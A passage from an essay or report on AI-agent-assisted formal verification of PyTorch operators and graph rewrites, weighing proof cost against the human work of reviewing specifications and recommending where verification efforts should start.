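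Sceptics reply that writing proofs was never the only bottleneck. Someone still has to decide what PyTorch's operators should do with invalid numbers, how much rounding error is acceptable, and whether a changed result in a new version is a bug or intended. An agent can propose answers, but accepting them all without review would defeat the purpose of the proof. Maintenance therefore includes reviewing each changed specification, and cheaper proofs don't reduce the cost of that review.

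Axon has evidence for both sides. Proofs took most of the agent's time, so making them faster to write would reduce the largest measured part of the work. The most serious remaining errors were in about 1,000 lines of processor model and printing code that could not be proved correct. The team found them in half an hour of testing because they could compare the model with a real processor. Where such a reference exists, as it does for individual operators and GPU instructions, testing can often find a wrong specification quickly. For a new training method, there may be no independent program to compare with, and people have to judge whether the specification matches what they intended.

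Graph rewrites and a small set of operators are therefore the better place to start, because they have short specifications and many models use them. A team could prove them correct once, cover the rest of its optimizer with certificates, and use the saved effort to review specifications. Capturing arbitrary Python is a much worse place to start, because its specification is large, incomplete and changes with every version of the language.
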